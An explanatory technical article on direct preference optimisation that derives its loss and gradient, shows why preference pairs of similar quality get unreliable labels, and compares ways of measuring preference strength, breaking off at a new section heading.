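# Weak preference pairs in direct preference optimisation, and weighting pairs by preference strength

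## What direct preference optimisation learns from a pair of responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example is a preference pair, a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model by reinforcement learning to score well on it.

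DPO uses two copies of a language model. The policy is the copy being trained. The reference model is a frozen copy from before DPO began, which has usually already learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers (supervised fine-tuning).

The label in a preference pair records which response was preferred, but not by how much. The difference in quality between the two responses is the reward gap, and a pair with a small gap is a weak pair. Weak pairs are common and raters mislabel them more often than clear ones, but plain DPO has no input that identifies which pairs are weak.

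### How a preference dataset comes about

DPO normally runs offline, on a dataset fixed before training starts. In Rafailov and colleagues' recipe, the fine-tuned model generates two responses to each prompt and a person picks the better one. People who build these datasets often sample more than two responses. For an experiment on film reviews, the same researchers sampled four completions for each of 25,000 review openings, scored them with a sentiment classifier, and formed all six possible pairs from each set.

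UltraFeedback is a public dataset of this kind in which the rater is a language model. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) describes it as containing 63,967 prompts, each with four responses drawn from a pool of seventeen models. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave an overall score from 1 to 10.

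The rule for turning ratings into pairs determines how many weak pairs are included. For their DPO baseline, Tsai and colleagues paired every response that had an average rating of 5, as the chosen one, with every response rated at least two points lower, as the rejected one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MWPO*, trained on a ready-made version of UltraFeedback with about 64,000 pairs. There are about as many prompts, so presumably few were dropped because their responses were too alike.

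For some tasks, the preference label can be close to certain. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained on programming problems where the chosen program had passed verification and the rejected one had failed at least one unit test. Most preference data concerns open-ended requests, which have no such test.

### From a reward gap to a probability

The logistic function turns any number into a probability:

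σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ(z) equals 0.5 at z = 0, approaches 1 for large positive z and 0 for large negative z, and satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z).

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, uses this function to connect quality with choice. Suppose every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a number that nobody observes directly. The model then assumes that a rater prefers response A to response B with probability

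P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

The rater picks the better response about 95% of the time at a reward gap of 3 and 73% of the time at a gap of 1. At a gap of 0.1, the rater picks it only 52.5% of the time, so the label is nearly random.

Only the difference between the rewards enters the formula, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change its result. The derivation of DPO depends on this. The model can fail because it gives each response a single number, and so cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). Tsai and colleagues give this limitation as a reason for looking beyond the model.

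### How DPO does without a reward model

RLHF looks for a policy π that earns a high reward without drifting far from the reference model, here written π₀. It maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. This problem has a known exact solution:

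π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities, scales up those of responses with high reward and scales down the rest. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, so it is impractical to compute, and the formula had therefore been of little direct use for training.

Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead:

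r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes their difference. What remains for each response is its implicit reward: β times the log of the ratio between the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give it. The implicit reward margin, a name that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, use, is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one:

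m = β log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]

Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(m) is the probability that the policy assigns to the label it was given, as *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also sets out. Fitting the policy by maximum likelihood means making the observed labels as probable as possible, and this gives the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ(m)

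*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) calls m the "implicit reward gap", a term that is easy to confuse with the reward gap. The margin m comes from the policy and changes at every training step. The reward gap is a property of the two responses, and a rater or reward model outside the policy has to estimate it.

### Which pairs move the policy most

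The gradient of the loss shows how strongly each pair pushes on the policy's parameters. The derivative of σ is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so the derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), which equals −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so m changes only through the policy's two log-probabilities, each multiplied by β. By the chain rule,

gradient of loss = −β × σ(−m) × [gradient of log π(chosen) − gradient of log π(rejected)]

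The bracketed term gives the direction of the update, towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is the gradient weight, which scales this pair's contribution to the update.

| Margin m | Probability of the label, σ(m) | Loss | Gradient weight, σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
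| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Pairs that the policy ranks against the label count most, and pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly count at all. Rafailov and colleagues report that this factor matters in practice, since a naive version of the method without it can make the language model degenerate. (Anyone checking the formula should use the main text of their paper. The derivation in its appendix has the two responses the wrong way round inside σ, which would give the most weight to pairs the policy already gets right.)

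The gradient weight rises towards 1 as the margin m falls. Qi and colleagues give its maximum as 1/2, at m = 0, because they leave out negative margins on the ground that well-aligned data should not produce them. Leaving them out matters for noisy data, where a negative margin can mean either that the policy ranks the pair wrongly or that the label is flipped and names the worse response as chosen, and the gradient weight is the same in both cases.

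### One pair in numbers

This example uses β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues (they used 0.5 for summarisation). The calculation needs four log-probabilities, one from each model for each response. The values below are invented but plausible for responses of about a hundred tokens.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −120 | −110 |
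| Log-probability under the policy | −114 | −112 |
| Policy minus reference | +6 | −2 |
| Implicit reward (× 0.1) | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The margin is m = 0.6 − (−0.2) = 0.8, so the policy gives the label a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37, and the gradient weight is σ(−0.8) = 0.31. If the label were flipped, the margin would be −0.8, the loss 1.17 and the weight 0.69, so the gradient would point in the opposite direction and be more than twice as large.

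The policy in this example still assigns the rejected response a higher log-probability than the chosen one (−112 against −114), although m is positive. This is because the margin measures change from the reference model, which assigned the rejected response a much higher probability to begin with.

A positive margin also does not mean that the chosen response has become more likely. If the policy's log-probabilities were −122 and −120, both responses would have lost probability, the implicit rewards would be −0.2 and −1.0, and m would again be 0.8. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) also notes that the margin can grow while both likelihoods fall, as long as the rejected one falls further.

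The scale of m also depends on β. With β = 0.5, the log-probabilities in the table give m = 4 and a gradient weight of 0.018, so a cut-off on m chosen for one value of β does not carry over to another.

### The order of the responses, without the distance

The loss and its gradient do not depend on how much better the chosen response was. They are the same whether a rater scored the two responses 9 and 2 or 9 and 8. At the first update, the policy equals the reference model, so m = 0 and the gradient weight is 1/2 for every pair in the dataset, whether the preference is clear or weak.

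Researchers have also found this outside language modelling. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) covers problems where the exact reward of every solution is known, and points out that a pair whose rewards differ by 0.01 gives the same signal as one whose rewards differ by 10. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that DPO pairs for image generators show which image is preferred but not by how much. One remedy, used by Xu and colleagues, is to multiply each pair's loss by its own weight.

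In principle, the policy could still learn the size of the reward gap from disagreement among labels. Suppose many raters judge the same two responses, A and B, and a fraction q of them prefer A. If m is the margin of A over B, the average loss is −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m), which is smallest when σ(m) = q. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, q equals σ(reward gap), so the best margin equals the reward gap. The policy would learn a margin of 0.1 from a 52.5% majority for A and about 3 from a 95% majority.

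But preference datasets seldom have that many labels per pair, and with a single label q is either 0 or 1. The loss then keeps falling as m grows, with no minimum at any finite margin, whether the preference is weak or clear. Nothing in the pair's own loss holds the margin down, though conflicting labels on similar pairs, the fading gradient weight and a short training run can.

Direct Nash Optimization, a related method that Tsai and colleagues re-implemented, has a theoretical version that uses the two-sided loss above, with a target probability computed from the estimated difference between the responses. Its practical version keeps only pairs whose ratings differ by enough that the target, after rescaling, is meant to be close to 1, which reduces the loss approximately to DPO's. The DPO loss can therefore be read as treating every label as certain, which is a fair approximation when one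 response is clearly better but a poor one when the preference is weak.

### The length-controlled win rate

Researchers usually judge whether a change to DPO helps by comparing the trained model's answers with another model's. AlpacaEval 2 is a common automatic benchmark with 805 instructions. The evaluated model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers and outputs the probability that it prefers the evaluated model's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

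The judge favours long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this bias in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by changing only the baseline model's instructions. The model's win rate rose from 50.0% to 64.3% when it was asked to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when it was asked to be concise. This bias is a particular problem for work on DPO. Annotators tend to prefer detailed responses, so chosen responses run longer than rejected ones, and Xu and colleagues note that policies trained with DPO write much longer answers than the models they started from. A raw win rate can therefore rise when the answers have only become longer.

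Dubois and colleagues correct for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

- which model wrote the answer
- how much longer or shorter it is than the baseline's, with diminishing effect for large differences
- how difficult the instruction is for the baseline

The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction over all the instructions with the length term set to zero. It estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

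With the correction, the baseline's score ranged only from 41.9% under the concise instructions to 51.6% under the detailed ones. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though the p-value for the difference was 0.07.

The correction adjusts for length but not for the judge's other biases. Tsai and colleagues cite a dummy model that reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% by returning the same adversarially crafted response to every instruction. They also cite a finding that judges favour models trained on data from a related model. This preference applies to their own main experiments, in which GPT-4o both rated the training data and judged the results.

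Papers also use different set-ups for the same benchmark. Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and reported win rates against GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues kept the default judge for one of their four models and used DeepSeek-v3 for the other three to save money. A difference of a few points between two policies therefore means very little unless the same judge compared both with the same baseline.

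## Why responses of similar quality get unreliable labels

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the label on a pair with reward gap g marks the worse response as preferred with probability σ(−g). The DPO loss nevertheless treats every label as certain.

| Reward gap g | Chance of a flipped label, σ(−g) | Labels needed for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | about 1,080 |
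| 0.5 | 38% | about 43 |
| 1 | 27% | 11 |
| 2 | 12% | 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 1 |

The gap between two responses has to reach about 1.1 before three in four labels are correct. This gap has no natural unit. A gap of 1 means only that a particular rater picks the better response 73% of the time. The same two responses can therefore have a larger gap for a careful rater than for a careless one, so whether a pair is weak depends partly on who labels it.

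### What happens when one model answers twice

Suppose a model answers the same prompt many times, and the rewards of its answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The difference D between the rewards of two independent answers is then also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation √2·s, because the two variances add up to 2s². This distribution doesn't depend on the average reward, so a very good model and a very poor one produce equally weak pairs if s is equally small for both.

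The expected flip rate is the average of σ(−|D|) over this distribution. It has no simple exact formula, but σ(z) always lies within 0.01 of Φ(z / 1.702), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Using Φ instead amounts to saying that the rater sees D plus a normal error E with standard deviation 1.702, and picks whichever response looks better. The label is wrong when D and D + E have opposite signs. For two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ, the chance of opposite signs is arccos(ρ)/π. Here ρ = √2·s / √(2s² + 1.702²), which gives

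expected flip rate ≈ arctan(1.702 / (√2·s)) / π

| Spread of rewards, s | Median gap | Pairs with a gap below 0.5 | Expected flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 52% | 37% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 1.91 | 14% | 17% |

Even at s = 2, about one label in six is wrong. Halving the rater's error has the same effect as doubling s, so a dataset labelled by a better rater belongs in a lower row of the table, even if the responses are the same.

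Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, considered a similar case. They assumed that the rater judges each response with a separate error, whose spread equals that of the rewards, and found that 75% of labels would be correct. In their simulation, 52.8% of labels were correct among pairs whose rewards differed by at most 0.2.

Their real labels were worse than that. They had the language model LLaMA-7B choose between responses, then compared its choices with those of a reward model trained on human preferences. The two agreed on 56% of pairs for helpfulness and 44% for harmlessness. With the larger LLaMA-30B, agreement was 66% and 46%. Similar quality alone cannot explain agreement below 50%, because a rater that cannot tell two responses apart would still agree half the time. LLaMA was probably choosing by the wrong criterion in the harmlessness pairs, and a wider gap in quality between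 the responses would not fix that.

### Where the claim comes from

The idea that sampling both responses from the same prompt produces noisy labels predates most work on DPO. Yang and colleagues made this point about AI feedback, where a language model does the labelling. In their example, a user wants help making an insulting claim about someone. One response suggests a tweet, and the other suggests wording the claim more generally. Both help the user do something unethical, yet the labelling model gave the second a 57.7% chance of being better. About 60% of the pairs in their data had an even smaller margin. To fix this, they generated the two responses from contrasting prompts.

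Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) extended the point to human labels in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They studied HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic, and reported that most pairs sampled from a fine-tuned model show only a weak preference. Xu and colleagues used both works to motivate their weighting of DPO pairs, arguing that noisy labels can obscure the training signal when the two responses are of similar quality.

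The argument fits the data for one of Xu and colleagues' four models better than the data for the other three. They trained that model on responses sampled for preference training and labelled by a small ranking model. They trained the other three on UltraFeedback, which mixes responses from many models. Differences between those models should widen the spread s, so UltraFeedback should contain fewer weak pairs than a dataset sampled from one model, but it still contains many.

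### Weak and wrongly ordered pairs in public datasets

*DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 rated the two responses equally in about 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the dataset with 61,000 pairs and reports that the ratings differed by less than one point in about half of the pairs, and by less than half a point in 12% (7,387 pairs).

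These counts are inconsistent, because every tie also differs by less than half a point. This is probably because the two groups used different versions of the dataset. Nath and colleagues used a cleaned release from the company Argilla, and versions can differ in which responses they pair and which score they compare. Anyone planning to drop or reweight UltraFeedback's weak pairs would need to count them in the release they will train on. GPT-4's rating points are not units of reward, so the flip rates above do not apply directly to a rating difference of 0.5 or 1.

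Counting wrongly ordered pairs requires judging them a second time. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored five open DPO datasets with a reward model that was not used to label them. In four of the five (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the reward model gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. A second reward model led to similar conclusions.

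HelpSteer's score differences clustered around zero, so most of its pairs are weak by this measure. The fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, had fewer wrongly ordered pairs. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that missing features and syntax errors make the worse program easier to recognise. Some pairs in this dataset were still close, because the two programs did the same thing and the chosen one just had extra comments.

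Not all of the 20–30% of pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the label have flipped labels, because reward models make mistakes too. If the reward model were wrong on 10% of pairs, independently of the labels, a disagreement rate of 25% would correspond to about 19% flipped labels. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, since the reward model and the labels are both likely to be wrong on the same close pairs. They may also share biases, such as a preference for long answers, and errors they share don't show up as disagreements.

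### How agreement changes with the gap

If similar quality makes labels unreliable, a second rater should agree with the original label less often as the quality gap between the responses shrinks. Wang and colleagues tested this on held-out HH-RLHF pairs. They scored each pair by the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's, averaged across ten reward models. They then sorted the pairs by this score, split them into groups of 500, and had GPT-4 label them again.

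| Average reward difference (chosen minus rejected) | GPT-4 agreed with the original label |
|---|---|
| Highest 500 pairs | 95.6% |
| Near zero | 54.4% |
| Lowest 500 pairs | 16.4% |

The figure near zero is almost exactly what the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a weak pair. In the lowest group, the reward models' scores for the two responses differ clearly, but in the opposite direction to the label, so these pairs are not weak. In one of them, about how to study for a test, the average difference was −5.86. If that were the true gap, the chance of a flipped label under the Bradley–Terry model would be about 0.3%.

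For about a quarter of pairs in the HH-RLHF training set, the reward models' average score was higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one. In some of these pairs, the responses will have been close in quality and the rater chose the lower-scoring one. The other labels in this group must come from rating mistakes, from raters applying different standards, or from a quality that raters valued but the reward models' scores did not reflect. Removing pairs with a small score gap would leave those labels in place.

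*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, shows the same decline when humans judge the strength of preference. Meta's raters marked how much better the chosen response was, on a scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". The reward models predicted the label most accurately for significantly better responses, and their accuracy fell steadily as the pairs grew more alike. Unreliable labels would produce this pattern, but so would correct labels if the reward models could not detect small differences. Accuracy figures alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

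People's agreement with one another gives a further check. Wang and colleagues cite an average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. Agreement is not accuracy, because two raters can agree on the worse response. In the normal model above, if two raters judge independently and have equally large errors,

agreement ≈ 1 − arccos(2s² / (2s² + 1.702²)) / π

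Agreement of 63% then corresponds to s ≈ 1.0 and a flip rate of 28%, and agreement of 72.6% to s ≈ 1.6 and a flip rate of 20%. This conversion is rough, and it underestimates the flip rate if the raters share a bias. But the results are close to the range that Djuhera and colleagues found by an entirely different method, so a reasonable working guess is that a fifth to a quarter of the labels in an uncleaned, open-ended preference dataset are flipped.

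The ratings from GPT-4 and LLaMA are now old, and stronger raters should order more of the close pairs correctly. But a stronger rater cannot help when two responses are equally good, because the pair has no correct order.

### The case for treating close labels as information

A rater who picks at random between two equally good answers has not made a mistake. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a nearly even split when the gap in quality is small, and maximum likelihood already allows for it. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) note in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if raters follow the model, the fitted preference probabilities converge to the true ones as the dataset grows.

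On this view, close pairs are the most informative about the size of the gap, because a comparison that always comes out the same way reveals little about how large the difference is. The statistical information that one label carries about the gap g is σ(g)(1 − σ(g)), which is 0.25 at a gap of zero and 0.045 at a gap of 3.

Dropping pairs because their label contradicts a reward model biases the labels that remain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 27% of labels should go against the better response when the true gap is 1, so a filter that deletes all of these makes a moderate preference look certain. Dropping pairs because their true gap is small does not cause this bias. Pang and colleagues cite a study in which filtering out difficult pairs made DPO worse on tests of trustworthiness.

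I find this objection correct as statistics, but it depends on having many labels.

When the quality gap between two responses is 0.1, a majority vote would need over a thousand labels to identify the better one reliably. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, and DPO can keep increasing the margin between the responses to fit that label, without limit.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that when a pair has few labels, the policy can rule out a response that some raters prefer. Suppose 80% of raters would prefer response A to response B, and the dataset holds three labels for the pair. There is a 52% chance that all three agree. If they do, the estimated preference is 100% for one response, the reward difference needed to explain it is infinite, and the best policy gives the losing response a probability of zero. This holds for every value of β, so the penalty for moving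 away from the reference model no longer restrains the policy. With a single label the estimate is always 100%, and one time in five the losing response is A, even though most raters prefer it.

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" traces DPO's overfitting to the log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)), where q is the probability that raters prefer one response to another. DPO in effect maximises this quantity, which grows without limit as q approaches 1. Raising q from 95% to 99% counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 84%. According to the paper, RLHF overfits less in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps it from fitting near-unanimous preferences completely. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise. The paper proposes identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the log-odds with q itself. Since q cannot exceed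 1, IPO aims for a finite margin between the two responses even when raters are unanimous.

The main question is whether a real policy memorises individual labels or averages over similar pairs. The argument for IPO applies to the optimum, where the policy can set the probability of each response separately. A language model shares its parameters across all pairs, and a short training run stops well before the optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a partial defence. Nath and colleagues are less hopeful because a policy usually has more parameters than the dataset has pairs.

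An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that averaging over many close pairs recovers little signal. They divided the HH-RLHF training set into tenths by the same average reward difference and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on pairs with differences near zero predicted held-out labels about as accurately as chance. If close labels added up to a usable signal, a tenth of the dataset should have been enough to do somewhat better. The experiment used reward models rather than DPO policies, but the loss has the same form. Close labels seem to carry some information, but too little to use with one label per pair.

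### Similar quality and similar wording

A preference label is unreliable when the two responses are similar in quality, whether or not they are similar in wording. Equally good responses can have almost no sentences in common, and a single digit can make one of two otherwise identical responses wrong. Similar wording causes a separate problem called likelihood displacement, in which training lowers the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one.

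| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Small reward gap** | Two programs that differ only in their comments: unreliable label, risk of displacement | Two good essays that take different lines: unreliable label |
| **Large reward gap** | Two calculations that differ in one digit: reliable label, risk of displacement | A refusal and a harmful answer: reliable label, little risk of displacement |

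The DPO loss permits displacement because the margin can grow while the probabilities of both responses fall. This is likely when the responses are similar, because an update that lowers the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of any text the model represents internally in much the same way. If the chosen response is close enough, this decrease can outweigh the increase it gets from being preferred. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the probability that both responses lose goes to other, unlabelled responses.

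DPO can move probability to responses that are worse than either response in the pair. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports cases where probability moved from the chosen responses to responses with the opposite meaning. DPO training meant to teach a model to refuse unsafe prompts could make it less likely to refuse. The paper measures similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which compares the model's internal representations of the two responses. Filtering out pairs with high length-adjusted scores prevented the harm. The labels in such pairs can be correct, so relabelling them would not have helped.

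Work on weak pairs often fails to separate unreliable labels from likelihood displacement. Pang and colleagues define a difficult pair by its small rating difference, but attribute its harm to likelihood displacement, citing Pal and colleagues (2024) among others. They trained LLaMA-3-8B with DPO on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and the length-controlled win rate fell as the rating differences shrank. Unreliable labels would produce the same decline. A rating difference is also a poor guide to the risk of displacement, which depends on how similarly the two responses are worded. UltraFeedback's responses come from many models, so two with equal ratings may be worded quite differently.

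Pang and colleagues also found that weak pairs became useful when the model was trained only to imitate the chosen response. Both explanations predict this. Imitation avoids displacement because it raises the probability of the chosen response directly, and a flipped label does little damage because the model then imitates a response that is almost as good as the other. To tell the explanations apart, an experiment would have to vary the reward gap while holding the similarity of the wording fixed.

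## Measuring how strong a preference is

Selecting, reweighting or relabelling weak pairs requires an estimate of each pair's reward gap. Every measure relies on a proxy for this gap, such as a rater's score or the policy's own probabilities. The measures differ in the resources they require and the errors they produce.

| Measure | When it is available | Extra work for 60,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
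| Graded human ratings | While people label the data | 60,000 graded comparisons, or ratings of 120,000 responses |
| Scores from an AI judge | Before training | 60,000 to 120,000 queries, more with repeats |
| Gap from one reward model | Before training | 120,000 forward passes (single runs over a text, with no generation) |
| Gaps from ten reward models | Before training | Ten training runs and 1.2 million forward passes |
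| Comparisons between preferences | Before training | 120,000 judgements at the usual setting, each covering four responses |
| Implicit reward margin | During training | None |

### Graded ratings from people

The simplest approach is to ask raters how much better the chosen response is. For NVIDIA's preference dataset HelpSteer3, several annotators judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. The sign shows which response the annotator preferred, and the size shows how strongly.

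*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests whether these grades carry information by withholding one annotator's judgement at a time. Stronger grades from the other annotators predicted better agreement with the withheld judgement. Withholding it is essential because the combined label is derived from the annotations. When the comparison reused those annotations, agreement was 100% at every strength above a tie.

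The audit doesn't show that the steps of the scale are equal, so a grade of 2 need not mean twice the gap of a grade of 1. It also can't distinguish a large difference in quality from a moderate one that raters judge consistently. This hardly matters for predicting flipped labels, because the flip rate depends on the gap relative to the rater's noise, but it matters more for estimating how much quality the policy would gain from a pair.

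In some datasets, people rate each response separately, and the difference between the ratings is used as the strength of the preference. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, point out that raters who agree on the better response may still use the scale differently. One might give the two responses 5 and 4, another 4 and 2. Rounding to whole numbers also adds error. Opinions of 4.4 and 4.6 become 4 and 5, and so do opinions of 3.6 and 5.4, so a recorded difference of 1 can stand for anything from almost 0 to almost 2.

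Direct comparisons avoid part of this problem but lose the common scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), the same five experts judged the same paintings with scores from 1 to 5 and with pairwise choices. The scores were noisier overall, but the pairwise rankings had arbitrary units, so they could not be compared across categories of painting. Preference data has the same difficulty across prompts, since finding the weak pairs in a dataset means comparing the gap between two poems with the gap between two programs.

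*ResponseRank* (2025) describes another option, a slider on which users answer each comparison with a number between −1 and 1, whose size should be proportional to the difference in reward. This gives finer steps than a short scale, but two users can still mean different things by 0.5. All of these methods collect strength during labelling, so adding it to an existing dataset means paying people to read every pair again.

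### Scores from an AI judge

A language model can grade an existing dataset much more cheaply. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists three ways to get a graded preference from a judge:

- ask for a choice several times and take the share of answers that favour one response
- ask for a numerical score
- read the probabilities that the judge gives to the two possible answers, and rescale them to add up to 1

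Measuring a weak preference by asking a judge to choose repeatedly takes many queries. If the judge picks response A 60% of the time, A's share of ten queries has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so 60% is hard to tell from an even split. With a hundred queries, the standard error falls to about 5 points. If the judge always returns its most probable answer, the share is 0 or 1 for every pair, and repeating the query adds no information.

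Reading the judge's probabilities takes one query but requires access to them. Suppose the judge gives log-probabilities of −0.4 to the answer "A" and −1.1 to the answer "B". After rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1, A has a probability of 0.67. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the implied reward gap is log(0.67 / 0.33) = 0.7, which equals the difference between the two log-probabilities.

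None of these numbers measures whether the judge is right. A judge that favours long answers will favour them on every repeat, so the preference will look strong. Judges can also favour whichever response comes first, so a careful user queries the judge with both orders and averages the results.

Pairs with the same score difference can differ in how useful they are for training. *AIR* (2025) compared groups of pairs with similar score differences but different absolute scores. Pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points better overall, and 9.22 points better on AlpacaEval 2, than pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. The paper attributes this to two competent responses giving a clearer signal, while two poor ones add noise. The policy may instead learn more from a good chosen response. Under either explanation, a pair scored 9 and 7 is more useful than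 one scored 3 and 1, although both differ by 2.

### The gap from a reward model

Subtracting a reward model's scores for the two responses gives an estimate of the reward gap. Djuhera and colleagues did this for their five datasets with FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

A raw reward depends partly on the prompt. Subtracting the rejected response's reward from the chosen response's removes anything the prompt adds equally to both. In most of these datasets, better-written prompts went with higher rewards for the chosen response, so a high reward for that response is not evidence of a strong preference.

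If the reward model fits the Bradley–Terry model well, σ(gap) is the probability that a rater agrees with the label. This needs checking, because the scale of the rewards can be off. Two reward models can put every pair in the same order while one gives gaps twice as large. If a pair has a gap of 1 under the first model and 2 under the second, the implied chance that its label is flipped is 27% under the first and 12% under the second. A cut-off such as "drop every pair with a gap below 1" therefore doesn't carry over between reward models, though "drop the tenth of pairs with the smallest gaps" does.

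To check the scale of the gaps, one can group a few hundred pairs by gap size, have people relabel them, and compare the agreement in each group with σ(gap). Without this check, the order of the gaps is more trustworthy than their size.

*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses in a pair is an effective indicator of the pair's quality as training data. But this measure is unreliable when the reward model is wrong. The model may score badly on kinds of prompt that were rare in its training data, and it may favour long or confidently phrased responses. If such an error produces a large score difference, it can't be told apart from a strong preference by the scores alone.

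### Agreement among ten reward models

Using several reward models shows where a single one is unsure. The best-known version, from January 2024, is the average over ten reward models by which Wang and colleagues sorted the HH-RLHF pairs. They worked as follows:

1. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, presenting the pairs in a different random order each time.
2. For each pair, every model scored both responses, which gave ten gaps (chosen minus rejected).
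3. The mean of the ten gaps was the pair's preference strength.
4. The standard deviation of the ten gaps showed how far the models disagreed.

With gᵢ for the gap from model i,

mean = (g₁ + … + g₁₀) / 10

standard deviation = square root of the average of (gᵢ − mean)²

The standard deviation across the models followed a U-shape, low for pairs with a mean near zero and higher towards both ends, so a small standard deviation does not indicate a strong preference. Suppose the ten gaps for one pair average about 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. They are close together, but the direction of the preference is in doubt. If the gaps for a second pair average about 4, with a standard deviation of 1, they are further apart but almost certainly all positive. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation correctly ranks the second pair as the stronger preference, whereas treating a low standard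 deviation as a sign of strength would favour the first.

The reward models that the researchers trained on separate tenths of the data, sorted by this mean, fell into three groups.

| Pairs, from lowest to highest mean gap | Effect on predicting held-out labels |
|---|---|
| Lowest 20% (negative mean) | Harmful |
| 20–40% (mean near zero) | Accuracy of about 50%, no better than chance |
| Remaining 60% | Clear improvement |

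Training on only the top tenth of pairs by preference strength did not give the best model, perhaps because a reward model learns little about subtle differences from pairs with an obvious one. So the measure is good at finding pairs that are useless or harmful for training a reward model, but a stronger preference does not always make a pair better for training.

One weakness in the design is that the models were used to assess the same labels they had trained on, which pulls each gap towards its label. Training on one half of the data and scoring the other half would avoid this.

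The ten models also share their training data, so they share many of their errors. If each model's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average over n models has variance

v × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

Averaging ten models with independent errors cuts the standard deviation of the error by 68%. If the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.5, the cut is only 26%, and a hundred models would do little better. If the raters consistently preferred longer answers, all ten models would learn to score longer answers higher, and their agreement would not be evidence of quality. Today, a few public reward models from different developers would probably give scores with more independent errors, and they would need no training.

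### Asking which of two preferences is stronger

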